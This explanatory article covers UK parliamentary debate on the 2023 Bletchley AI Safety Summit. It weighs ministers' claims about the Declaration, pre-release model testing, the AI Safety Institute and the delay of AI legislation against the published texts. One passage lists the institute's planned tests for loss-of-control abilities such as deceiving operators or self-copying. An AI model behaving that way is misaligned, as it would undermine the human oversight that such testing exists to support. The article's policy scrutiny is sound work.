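# UK parliamentary statements and debate on the Bletchley AI Safety Summit of November 2023

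## The summit and what Parliament had heard before it, June to 7 November 2023

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a Second World War codebreaking site. The summit focused on "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before their release. Ministers then reported to both Houses of Parliament and took questions from MPs in the House of Commons and peers in the House of Lords. They had faced one of these questions, whether the UK would pass a law on AI, since the summer.

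About 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Nine days before the summit opened, a junior minister had given an MP a figure of "around 100" in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Scully, 2023). The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 other governments, including the United States, China, India, Nigeria and Ukraine. It also has about 40 companies and industry bodies, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, and a slightly larger number of universities, academies and campaign groups. The United Nations and the European Commission sent representatives too.

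Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cited a warning from dozens of experts a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do, and Sunak argued that no one country could deal with this alone. The government also had a national motive, and the release emphasised that the UK ranked third in the world in AI and said that leaving the EU allowed it to act more quickly. Over the summer Sunak said he wanted the UK to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", a phrase that LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit* (2023) repeated when the delegates arrived. By October he had largely stopped using regulation as a selling point.

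The government published five objectives on 4 September:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
2. a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, including ways to evaluate what models can do, and new standards;
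5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

None of the five committed anyone to legislation. The first day was for open discussion. *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out four themes for the morning: risks to global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. In the afternoon the delegates discussed what developers, policymakers and scientists should each do next. On the second day government leaders, AI developers and some civil society representatives met to discuss collaboration, which led to the plan for testing models.

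### Who spoke for whom

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister, called the summit, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran it. Michelle Donelan, the department's Secretary of State, made the main statement to the Commons afterwards, recorded as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) in Hansard, the official report of what members say in Parliament. Two junior ministers worked under her. Paul Scully, Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, sat in the Commons and answered many of the written questions. Viscount Camrose, a hereditary peer and Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, answered in the Lords.

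Matt Rodda spoke on AI for Labour, the main opposition party. Before the summit began, Alex Davies-Jones, another Labour technology spokesperson, accused the government of keeping the party "in the dark" about the plans, PoliticsHome reported. But the most awkward questions for ministers came from their own side. Greg Clark, Conservative MP for Tunbridge Wells, chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party select committee that questions ministers and publishes reports.

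### The AI White Paper

The policy that ministers were defending through all of this was the AI White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Donelan had presented to Parliament on 29 March. In it the government proposed no new AI regulator and, to begin with, no new law. Existing regulators would apply five principles to AI within their own fields:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust;
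- they should be as open and as easy to explain as their use requires;
- they should treat people fairly;
- someone should oversee them and answer for what they do;
- people should be able to challenge a harmful outcome or decision and have it put right.

The argument was that rigid legal requirements would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond as the technology changed, and that medicines and nuclear regulators already knew the risks in their own sectors.

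Regulators can ignore principles that have no legal force, and some of the people the government consulted had asked for something firmer. The government therefore wrote that after a first period of implementation, and "when parliamentary time allows", it expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. The duty would require regulators to take the principles into account but let them judge what the principles required in a given case. The government would not introduce the duty if its monitoring found that the framework worked well enough without one.

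This promise was modest and depended on both time and need. Even if the government had kept it in full, the duty would have applied to regulators, not to the companies that build frontier models.

### Questions from June to October

Camrose first answered questions about the summit in the Lords on 26 June, five days after the White Paper consultation closed (Hansard, 2023). Lord Harries of Pentregarth, an independent peer, asked whether China had responded to Sunak's plans and whether the International Atomic Energy Agency might be a model for monitoring AI. Camrose replied that China ranked second in the world in AI capabilities and that he "would not therefore envisage excluding" it, though the government would have to keep the associated risks in mind. He did not answer the question about the agency. The Archbishop of York worried that the summit would be a gathering of business leaders,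 and asked about civil society. Camrose said that the guest list was still undecided but that there would be "a broad church", and judging by the attendee list, he was right.

Camrose was less forthcoming on regulation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked how the government could reconcile a "tentative and voluntary" White Paper with a Prime Minister who spoke of an existential threat, and whether a "screeching U-turn" was coming. Camrose rejected the word "tentative". He said the White Paper aimed to avoid duplicating the work of existing regulators, avoid singling out technologies that were changing quickly, and stay adaptable. His answer explained the White Paper's approach but did not resolve the mismatch Clement-Jones saw between that approach and the scale of the threat.

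Eight days later Sunak appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister (*Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2023). Clark asked whether the summit was for like-minded countries or for everyone, including China and Russia. Sunak called it "quite early thinking" and twice mentioned people or countries that thought alike, which is in some tension with what Camrose had just told the Lords. Clark then asked whether there would be an AI bill in the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and lists the bills the government plans to bring. Sunak would not comment on the next session, but thought the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". The safeguards he said it might want included watermarks on AI output, disclosure before a model's release, and the reporting and licensing of large training runs. Clark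 objected that the companies themselves "are calling for legislation". Sunak replied that the companies wanted guard rails, and that the early stages might need only access to the models and evaluation of their safety.

The government went on to follow that last answer fairly closely. Licensing made little progress. When an MP followed up on it in writing, Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 20 July that new measures "could include" the reporting and licensing of large training runs, but that the government must first evaluate any proposal rigorously. Neither of Sunak's autumn speeches mentions licensing.

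Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) records that on 19 July Clark also asked Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave, to confirm that the "due regard" duty would be in the next session's programme. He argued that this was urgent because AI was spreading at a "blistering pace" and the coming King's Speech would be the last opportunity until 2025. Smith agreed that the duty was in the White Paper but said she could not commit to the contents of the speech. At the end of August Clark's committee published an interim report that named 12 challenges for AI governance and urged ministers to legislate in the new session. Computer Weekly's *MPs say UK at real risk of falling behind on AI regulation* (2023) reported the committee's warning that the UK might otherwise be "left behind" by laws elsewhere.

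*UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) gave Parliament its fullest account of the summit before it took place. It was a written statement, which ministers publish in the parliamentary record without a debate, and it was issued on 19 September. Camrose made the same statement in the Lords. It gave the dates, the place and the five objectives, and limited the summit to risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse, with biosecurity as the example. It also reported on the Frontier AI Taskforce, a £100 million expert team inside government led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, whose advisers now included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On regulation, the government mostly asked members to wait. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the White Paper, and the government would reply "later this year" so that it could take account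 of what happened at Bletchley. In July Smith had promised proposals in the autumn. The government was now using the summit as a reason to delay its domestic answer, which was sensible only if the delegates were going to settle something about regulation.

On 24 October, a week before the summit, peers questioned Camrose again, and he gave two answers that are hard to reconcile (Hansard, 2023). Clement-Jones quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. Camrose replied that nobody yet understood the risks or the potential of AI well enough to regulate without being "premature", and that regulating too early would burden businesses needlessly or miss unforeseen dangers. A few minutes later Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, for Labour, asked about reports that the government wanted technology companies to agree voluntary guidelines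 at the summit. Camrose said that the voluntary agreement was an American one, between the companies and the White House. He said the government welcomed it, "although it needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary", and that the summit would discuss this.

It is hard to see how a commitment could be made non-voluntary without a binding rule, which he had just called premature. He may have been speaking loosely, and no peer challenged him. According to the UK government's summary, several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course", and the delegates left the matter for later meetings.

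### Sunak's two speeches

Sunak set out his position in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October. The government had published its analysis of the risks that day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and he summarised the findings. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to spread fear, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the most unlikely and extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over this last risk, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

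He then said that only the developers were testing the safety of their models, that competition pushed them to build quickly, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Although these points sound like the start of a case for regulation, he concluded that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". He gave two reasons. The first was a presumption in favour of innovation, which would apply however much anyone knew about AI. For the second, he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". This second reason supports only a delay, and it weakens as understanding improves.

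He proposed building expertise inside government instead of legislating. He announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body that would examine and test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme dangers. He also proposed an international expert panel, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. He said the companies had already trusted the UK with "privileged access" to their models, but mentioned no power to demand that access if a company withheld it.

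By the time he closed the summit on 2 November, in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he had four results to announce:

- Every country present had signed the Declaration.
- All of them had backed the science report, which Bengio would chair.
- "Like-minded governments and AI companies" had agreed to work together on testing new models before release, and the new institute would aim to be ready for the next generation of models in 2024.
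- South Korea and France would host further summits.

He believed all this would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". MPs could not question him about it that day, because he was speaking at Bletchley and Parliament was between sessions.

Both speeches defended the invitation to China, which Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, had urged him to withdraw (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China to attend flagship AI summit*). Truss wanted him to work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Scully had put the government's case to the Commons on 17 October, arguing that it could not protect the public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations (Scully, 2023, *China*). China came and signed the Declaration, and Sunak told the summit that those who had opposed inviting it,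 and those who had thought it would never agree, "were wrong".

### The King's Speech

Parliament returned on 7 November for the King's Speech, which the government writes and the King reads out. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had noted in its guide to the speech that ministers did not intend to legislate on AI at this stage. The text in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2023) has one sentence on AI safety, a promise that the UK would "continue to lead international discussions" so that AI "is developed safely". The government also said it would encourage innovation in machine learning and introduce new legal frameworks for self-driving vehicles and new competition rules for digital markets. The speech did not include a bill on AI or mention the "due regard" duty.

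## What ministers said the summit had achieved, 7 to 9 November 2023

Sunak did not mention the summit when he spoke in the Commons debate on the King's Speech on 7 November. He talked about energy, smoking, schools, railways and crime, and came closest to AI with a phrase about "the opportunities of a new technological age" (Hansard, 2023). At Prime Minister's Questions eight days later, the subject came up only when Keir Starmer, the Labour leader, taunted Sunak about it. Starmer said Sunak had "even found time to fanboy Elon Musk", presumably meaning their conversation on the last night of the summit, and liked to think of himself as "the country's first AI PM". Sunak answered with the inflation figures (Hansard, 2023).

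Donelan made an oral statement to MPs on 9 November, after which they could question her. Scully published a written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), with the reference HCWS21. Peers received the same text under the reference HLWS22. Nobody seems to have repeated Donelan's statement in the Lords that day, so peers had no minister to question.

By then MPs had already heard a more careful account. On 8 November Clark's committee had questioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and Emran Mian, the DSIT director general for digital technologies (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Clifford had worked on the summit for months and plainly thought it had gone well, so his evidence carries most weight where he played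 down what anyone had promised. Donelan told the House that the summit was "a turning point in our history". Asked whether AI might become sentient, Clifford thought it extremely unlikely, but he said the world needed to prepare for human-level AI, with or without sentience, and that the summit was "a small step in that direction".

Donelan's main claims compare with the documents and the officials' evidence as follows:

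| Donelan, 9 November | Published text | Clifford or Mian, 8 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries "agreed on" human rights, transparency, fairness, regulation and more | Countries recognised that these subjects need attention | Clifford: a communiqué, not a treaty |
| An agreement on "Government-led testing" before release | Governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests | Clifford: non-binding |
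| China signed and agreed to keep collaborating | China joined the Declaration but not the testing statement | Clifford: the testing session was always for like-minded countries |
| The institute existed "to all intents and purposes" | The taskforce became the institute at once | Mian: not "fully operational" |
| Funding for the rest of the decade | Funding continues if the institute can show it still needs the money | Mian: £100 million over two years, then the same level |
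| Safety summits in South Korea and France | Scully: a "mini virtual Summit" in Korea, then one in person in France | Clifford: dates not yet confirmed |

### The Bletchley Declaration

Donelan was right about who had joined, as the list of participants in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) confirms. She was also right that the countries wanted AI to be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. The declaration uses almost the same words.

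Donelan's next sentence overstated the text. She said the countries had "agreed on" the protection of human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. The countries had welcomed "the recognition that" all this "needs to be addressed", and added that these issues were critically important and that addressing them was urgent. They agreed on a list of topics but did not set out what human rights require of an AI developer, or what counts as fair. It would have been very surprising if they had, given that China, Saudi Arabia and the United States all took part. Because the list includes "regulation", Donelan's claim, taken literally, meant that the UK had agreed with China and the EU about regulating AI. In the same speech, she defended her decision not to legislate yet.

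A moment later, Donelan similarly turned an appeal for openness into a promise by governments to act, saying "We also agreed to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities." In the Declaration, the countries encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open and accountable about their plans to do those things. That sentence follows one about the responsibilities of frontier developers, so it is most obviously aimed at the companies.

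The governments themselves made some softer commitments. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, to build a shared scientific understanding of them, and to develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning each country would write its own. These policies were to include evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and expertise in the public sector. But the countries noted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each government largely free to do what it already planned.

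Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, asked whether the Declaration was binding. Clifford said it was a communiqué that conveyed "the sense of the countries". It created no formal obligations. Donelan never said that it did, but an MP who heard "agreed" and "signed" several times in a few minutes could easily have thought so.

According to Clifford, governments had disagreed about what "frontier AI" meant before the negotiations, and the Declaration was their first shared statement of what it is and what its risks are. The signatories, including China and the United States, accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Clifford said the drafters had to keep the document "relatively high-level" to reach agreement.

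He also acknowledged disagreements that the summit had left unsettled. One was over open-source models, which a developer releases in full for anyone to use or alter. Their supporters value the transparency and do not want a few American companies to control the technology, while their opponents fear that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released. Delegates also disagreed over whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and over what countries without their own frontier companies should expect from the few that have them. Scully acknowledged some of this in his written statement, where he reported "a range of views" on which risks should come first. Donelan mentioned "diverse and conflicting views" only to say that the countries had arrived with them and overcome them.

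### China's part

Donelan emphasised China's participation. She told the House that some people had said China would not come, then that it would never sign, and then that it would not agree to work with the others in the long term, and that it had done all three. China did attend and sign. For the third point, she could cite the Declaration's general resolution to keep cooperating and China's support for the international science report. Clifford was more cautious, saying that he "would expect" China to take part in the next summit but that a lot of diplomatic work had to be done first.

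She then said "but we went further" and turned to the testing agreement, without telling MPs that China was not part of it. Clifford had explained this to the committee the day before, when the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked about conflicting press reports. The second day of the summit had two sets of meetings. Donelan chaired the meetings for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, and these produced the agreement on the science report. Sunak chaired the meetings for like-minded countries and companies, which produced the testing agreement.

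Clifford said that China had not refused anything. The organisers had decided early on to hold a session for "like-mindeds only". One reason was jurisdiction, since Chinese AI companies served only customers in China and Western ones only customers outside it. The other was security. The tests would be "quite intrusive" and would draw on national security agencies' knowledge, so he thought they suited countries with shared values and a long record of security cooperation. Speaking as a non-expert, he added that China already had stricter controls on its AI companies than any Western country, partly because a state without free speech has to tightly restrict its models.

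The security reason is much stronger than the jurisdiction one. A government that tests whether a model can help someone plan a biological attack has to reveal what it knows about such attacks, and it is hard to imagine Britain doing this in front of Chinese officials. The jurisdiction argument applies only to models that stay on their developers' servers. Anyone can download an open-source model, wherever its developer does business, and Clifford himself had named open source as one of the hardest problems the summit left unresolved. Bell also pointed out that the separation between the two markets could end. Clifford replied that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, but that the standards might converge over time.

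The two achievements Donelan praised most highly, bringing China to the summit and agreeing to test models, involved different groups of countries.

### The testing agreement

Donelan said the government had "surpassed all expectations" by securing an agreement on government-led testing of models before deployment, and called it "truly a game changer". Clifford also thought highly of the agreement, for reasons that explain why governments wanted a role in testing.

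Clifford told the committee that when OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, it spent six months testing the model, mostly by itself but with a few outside contractors. He thought this was responsible, but said a private company could not test properly for the worst cyber or biological threats because it lacked the secret knowledge needed. OpenAI had also been able to take its time because it had no serious rival. He said that in 2024 several companies would release models that had cost perhaps 10 to 100 times as much, and that they would go without customers for each month they spent testing. The agreement established that the state had a part in this work, and Clifford hoped it would lead in time to common standards for calling a model safe.

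The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from Sunak's session, lists the European Union and ten countries: the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. It also lists ten company names, but Google and Google DeepMind appear separately, which is why Clifford spoke of nine companies. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French start-up that favours open source, and Musk's xAI.

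These participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations took place before and after release. They planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own ability to test, work towards shared methods, and share results where safe. Developers remained responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests, so it is hard to describe the testing as "government-led".

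The text also contains no explicit promise by any company to hand over a model. Clifford told Butler that she would find one there, covering access for tests of extreme national security risks. Scully also wrote that the UK had welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to let the institute test their models before deployment. The companies may well have made such commitments at the meeting, but the statement published in their names goes no further than collaboration. It also has nothing about what should happen if a test shows that a model is dangerous, such as delaying its release.

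Scully's wording was mostly closer to the text than Donelan's. He first listed "a joint agreement" for models to undergo tests before and after release. He later called it "a plan for safety testing" and said the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models. In its press release on 2 November, the UK Government (2023) had also announced a "plan", which it called "ground-breaking". AISI's short summary, *First AI Safety Summit*, records that leaders and companies agreed on "the importance of testing".

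Clifford said this was "a non-binding agreement" and that in theory the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. He argued for the agreement on the grounds that companies face commercial pressure to release models early, but the same pressure gives them a reason to cut short a voluntary test. Donelan nevertheless assured MPs that "there will be pre-deployment testing" of the models due in the next six months, although she had no power to make the companies comply.

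The government had also not asked for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with the right computers could use to run a copy. Clifford said the testers did not need them yet. He held that government should examine a model in whatever form the public would get it. If the company offers a chatbot, the testers use the chatbot. If customers can fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, the testers should be able to do that too. If the company plans to release the model in full, the testers need all of it.

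Clifford's principle is a sensible rule for finding out what an ordinary customer could do with a product, but it does not cover someone who steals the weights and removes the safeguards. The government listed "insecure model weights" among its concerns when it described the new institute. Clifford thought many of the companies would say the principle did not go far enough.

### The AI Safety Institute

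The body that would do Britain's share of the testing was the new AI Safety Institute, which the government described in a paper it presented to Parliament, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The first evaluations would probably cover four subjects:

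- abilities that could help people do harm, for example in cybercrime or biology;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and its protection against attack;
- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

The institute would not be a regulator. It would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for decisions about release. The government also warned that evaluations might miss some of what a model could do, and might not be able to confirm that its safeguards worked. It hoped for better-informed decisions and an early warning of the worst dangers. Even with full access and plenty of time, the testers could report their findings to a company and ministers but could not stop a launch, which limits how much the testing agreement could change.

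Donelan and Mian disagreed less than their words suggest about whether the institute existed yet. Luke Evans, a Conservative MP, asked Donelan how soon the government would set it up and how soon there would be results. She replied that "to all intents and purposes" this had already happened, because the institute was the next stage of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Her answer is consistent with the government's paper, under which the taskforce became the institute "as of today" and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Mian first told Butler that the institute was "in many ways" fully up and running. When she pressed him, he said, "I would not say that it is fully operational," because it still had to build up its team and its science. It also had no chief executive yet.

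Researchers from the AI Safety Institute opened the summit's round tables with demonstrations. In one, a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when the messages contained hints that the user was working class. Mian admitted that much of this early work had not been peer reviewed. Donelan's claim that the institute was the world's first of its kind was reasonable. The United States had announced its own shortly before the summit, but Mian spoke of it as something the Americans "may create", while the British team was already at work.

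Donelan told MPs that the government had "confirmed funding for the institute for the rest of the decade". Mian gave the amount as £100 million for the rest of the spending period (that financial year and the next), with the same level continuing until 2030. In its paper, the government said it would repeat the 2024–25 budget each year, "subject to" the institute showing that it still needed that much public money, a condition Donelan left out. Neither Mian nor the paper gave a separate figure for 2024–25, so MPs could not work out what the commitment was worth over the decade.

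Access to models was less settled than the speech implied. Over the summer Sunak had announced that three leading companies would open their models to the taskforce, and Donelan said the taskforce had "already begun testing". But according to Clifford, officials were still negotiating formal agreements with the three companies, and these were "hugely complex" because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. He said one term was that the companies would not record the testers' questions or use them in future models. The government wrote in its paper that it "will seek" the same access for the institute, so the taskforce's arrangements did not carry over automatically.

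### The science report, company policies and later summits

Donelan gave half a sentence to the State of the Science report, listing it among the things the countries had agreed in the Declaration. They had in fact agreed to support it in a separate document, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and the UK commissioned the report and chose Bengio to chair it. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Each of the 28 countries would nominate experts, and Clifford said the organisers had asked for people without large commercial interests. China's willingness to take part makes the report one of the summit's more solid results. Bell worried that a report from so many countries would be out of date when it appeared. Clifford answered that it would be ready within six months, for the next summit, just before the new models arrived.

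She also said the government had "secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies", which would create "a race to the top". Scully named the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had responded to a paper on good practice that the government published before the summit. Publication lets outsiders compare the policies and hold each company to what it promised, but each company decided what to promise. Mistral and xAI, which joined the testing session, are not on Scully's list.

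On the summit's last objective, using AI for good, Scully mostly listed funding, including £100 million for AI in the life sciences and £118 million for AI skills. Apart from an £80 million programme in Africa with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners, he did not present these as joint commitments by the countries at Bletchley.

The two ministers described the next meetings differently on the same day. Donelan told the Commons that she had secured "future AI safety summits" in South Korea in six months and France in a year. Scully said in his statement that South Korea had agreed to "co-host a mini virtual Summit on AI" and that France would host the next in-person meeting. Clifford counted the two meetings among the summit's main achievements because, he said, they would keep the subject on the international agenda and give governments a deadline for showing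 progress. When Bell asked whether both would focus on safety, Clifford said that was up to the hosts, but that they had accepted on that basis.

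## What MPs and peers asked, and the answers, November and December 2023

Most members liked the summit. According to Hansard, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party (SNP) all welcomed parts of it after Donelan's statement on 9 November. Over the next five weeks, in both Houses and in committee, members argued with ministers mostly about the decision to rely on companies' promises instead of a law.

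### Whether to legislate

Rodda asked Donelan what would compel a new company developing advanced models to join the voluntary scheme, and what would stop a company that had joined from leaving. He pointed out that the King's Speech included a bill on pedicabs in London but not one on frontier AI. He also thought Sunak was confusing the public by warning of dangers to their way of life and then saying he was in no rush to regulate.

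Donelan answered neither question. She gave the first version of an argument that she and Camrose would repeat, with small variations, into December:

1. It takes about a year to pass a law.
2. Companies would release their next models within six months, so the government needed something faster, and it had the testing agreement.
3. Nobody understood the risks well enough to write a good law, and a bad one would stifle innovation.
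4. AI was not unregulated in the meantime, because existing law and existing regulators already covered it.

This was an argument for delay, and both ministers accepted that the delay would end. Donelan told Clark that "we will eventually have to legislate". Camrose went further on 28 November, in evidence recorded in the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He suspected that there would "inevitably come a point" when binding requirements fell on both "the regulators and the regulated", whereas the White Paper had expected a duty on regulators only.

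The first two steps explain why the government wanted voluntary testing straight away, but not why it couldn't start on a bill at the same time. By Donelan's own estimate, a bill introduced in November 2023 would have become law in late 2024, too late for the next models but in time for the ones after them.

The third step is the strongest, at least against a detailed law on frontier models. Camrose defended it in the Lords on 14 November, when Lord Bassam, for Labour, asked whether the UK would copy the executive order on AI that President Biden had just signed. Clement-Jones asked whether Camrose was embarrassed that pedicabs seemed to matter more to the government than AI. Camrose said he was "not embarrassed in the slightest", according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes Hansard. He cited Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who had said that regulating AI now would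 be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925. Camrose said people could grasp in theory what the technology might do but lacked the evidence to regulate it properly.

The comparison works for some kinds of law but not others. Nobody in 1925 could have written safety rules for jet airliners, but a government could sensibly have asked to inspect an aeroplane before it carried passengers. Similarly, ministers wouldn't need to know a model's risks before making it a legal duty to submit the model for testing, because they would learn about the risks from the tests. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, made a related point later that day, in the debate published in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2023). He said people never fully know, but already knew enough about politics, economics and ethics to put principles such as fairness and accessibility on a regulatory footing.

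Ministers had some support for waiting to legislate. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee who had followed AI for seven years, told Donelan on 13 December that she had been right to leave a bill out of the King's Speech. He said everyone was calling for legislation, but nobody was telling the committee what a bill should contain. At the committee's November hearing, he had cited Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thought that almost all the necessary regulation already existed. Lord Willetts, a Conservative peer, argued in the Lords that existing laws apply to a new technology even before Parliament writes specific rules for it. Trying to make a biological weapon was already a crime, he said, with or without AI.

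Metcalfe's complaint was fair about many of the speeches, but Clark had a specific proposal. On 9 November he asked Donelan to "think again" about the "due regard" duty. On 13 December, at the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he asked her how a one-clause bill imposing that duty would stifle innovation. She replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway and that the White Paper gave them some consistency. He asked again what the problem would be. She said that the duty was "only one aspect" of what people might want in a law, and he pointed out that it was the aspect the government had said would be needed. She said it would be "very peculiar" to pass a one-clause bill on that alone.

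This answer is weak because the government had written the principles and was already asking regulators to follow them, so it could hardly claim not to know the risks. Clark understood her to want a broader bill than the one envisaged in the White Paper, but she said the government had not decided its contents or timing, though she ruled out a bill in that session of Parliament.

Mian had given a better reason on 8 November, that the regulators were already acting without the duty. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had taken at least two significant enforcement actions over AI, and the Competition and Markets Authority had published a first report on the large models. The department had seen no evidence that any regulator lacked powers. Clark asked which regulator would stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian said the Electoral Commission was responsible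 for the integrity of elections, but he could not say whether it had the powers it needed. Clark thought it would be a "bizarre remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed adjusting for AI.

Mian replied that the law was changing. Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. He called the decision not to go further "really finely balanced". Clark said this proved his point, since two regulators were getting new powers only because bills happened to exist for them. Clifford added that, outside the frontier models, AI mostly made existing problems bigger, so regulators needed people and skills more than powers. Clark accepted that this might be true but thought it "worth checking".

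Five weeks later the government had still not published a check. Donelan said any single analysis of the gaps would be out of date in months. Sarah Munby, the department's top civil servant, said officials were going through the regulators systematically, and some regulators that had at first thought they needed new powers no longer did. If she was right, this is decent evidence for the fourth step, but MPs had to take her word for it. Donelan had told the Commons on 9 November that the response to the White Paper would come "within the year", but she now promised it for the beginning of 2024.

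Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, attacked the policy on commercial grounds. He argued that British companies would comply with American and European rules in order to sell in those markets, leaving the UK with "external regulation and none of our own". He also thought that clear rules gave innovators certainty. Camrose replied that UK regulation should be "highly interoperable" with other countries' rules, and listed the British laws that already applied to AI, including data protection, equality, human rights and competition law. The list answers the charge that AI was unregulated, but the aim of interoperability, if anything, supports Browne's main point, because a country that fits its rules to those of larger markets has less say over them. Donelan replied in December that the EU's new AI office would take two or three years to become fully functional, while the UK could test models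 now. This was an advantage in testing, but it gave Britain no influence over what the EU would require.

Camrose came closest to answering Rodda's two questions on 28 November. The Bishop of Leeds, a member of the Lords committee, asked him about mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and then what sanction a business would face if it declined the government's safety suggestions. Camrose said that the business might be breaking an existing rule, which would carry its own penalty. If not, the refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate", and the government would move quickly. But Donelan's case rested on legislation being slow. If a company refused to hand over a model a month before its release, a law that took a year would come too late. Camrose also said that the largest labs had "all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models", which is more than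 they had promised in their published statement.

Baroness Jones, opening for Labour in the King's Speech debate, told peers that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models. She said that such models, left unchecked, could spread misinformation, undermine elections and help terrorists to build weapons. Rodda had made the same demand in the Commons, and Bassam promised swift "checks" on the companies. None of the three explained what the regulation would require, who would enforce it or whether it would include a power to block a model's release. Metcalfe's question about what exactly Parliament should enact was therefore a good one.

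On 22 November Holmes introduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords as a private member's bill, meaning that no minister had brought it. According to SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023), it would create an AI Authority to monitor regulation and require organisations that develop or use AI to test it thoroughly and be open about it. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK House of Lords introduce bill setting the stage for AI regulation* (2023) described the bill as less likely to pass because the government had its own plans for the subject.

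The Liberal Democrat MP Jamie Stone asked whether Donelan would hold talks with all the parties about future legislation, since governments change. She said she was "more than happy" to convene a meeting.

### Present harms and frontier risks

Clark supported the work on frontier models but thought the government was neglecting AI already in use. Luke Evans agreed with him in the Commons, and said the world was still working out how to regulate the web 30 years after it became public. At the hearing on 8 November, Clark read out draft US guidance that would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and to report on how it used AI in matters such as facial matching, asylum decisions and tenant screening. The nearest British equivalent was a voluntary standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. Clark said it had produced only six reports in more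 than a year.

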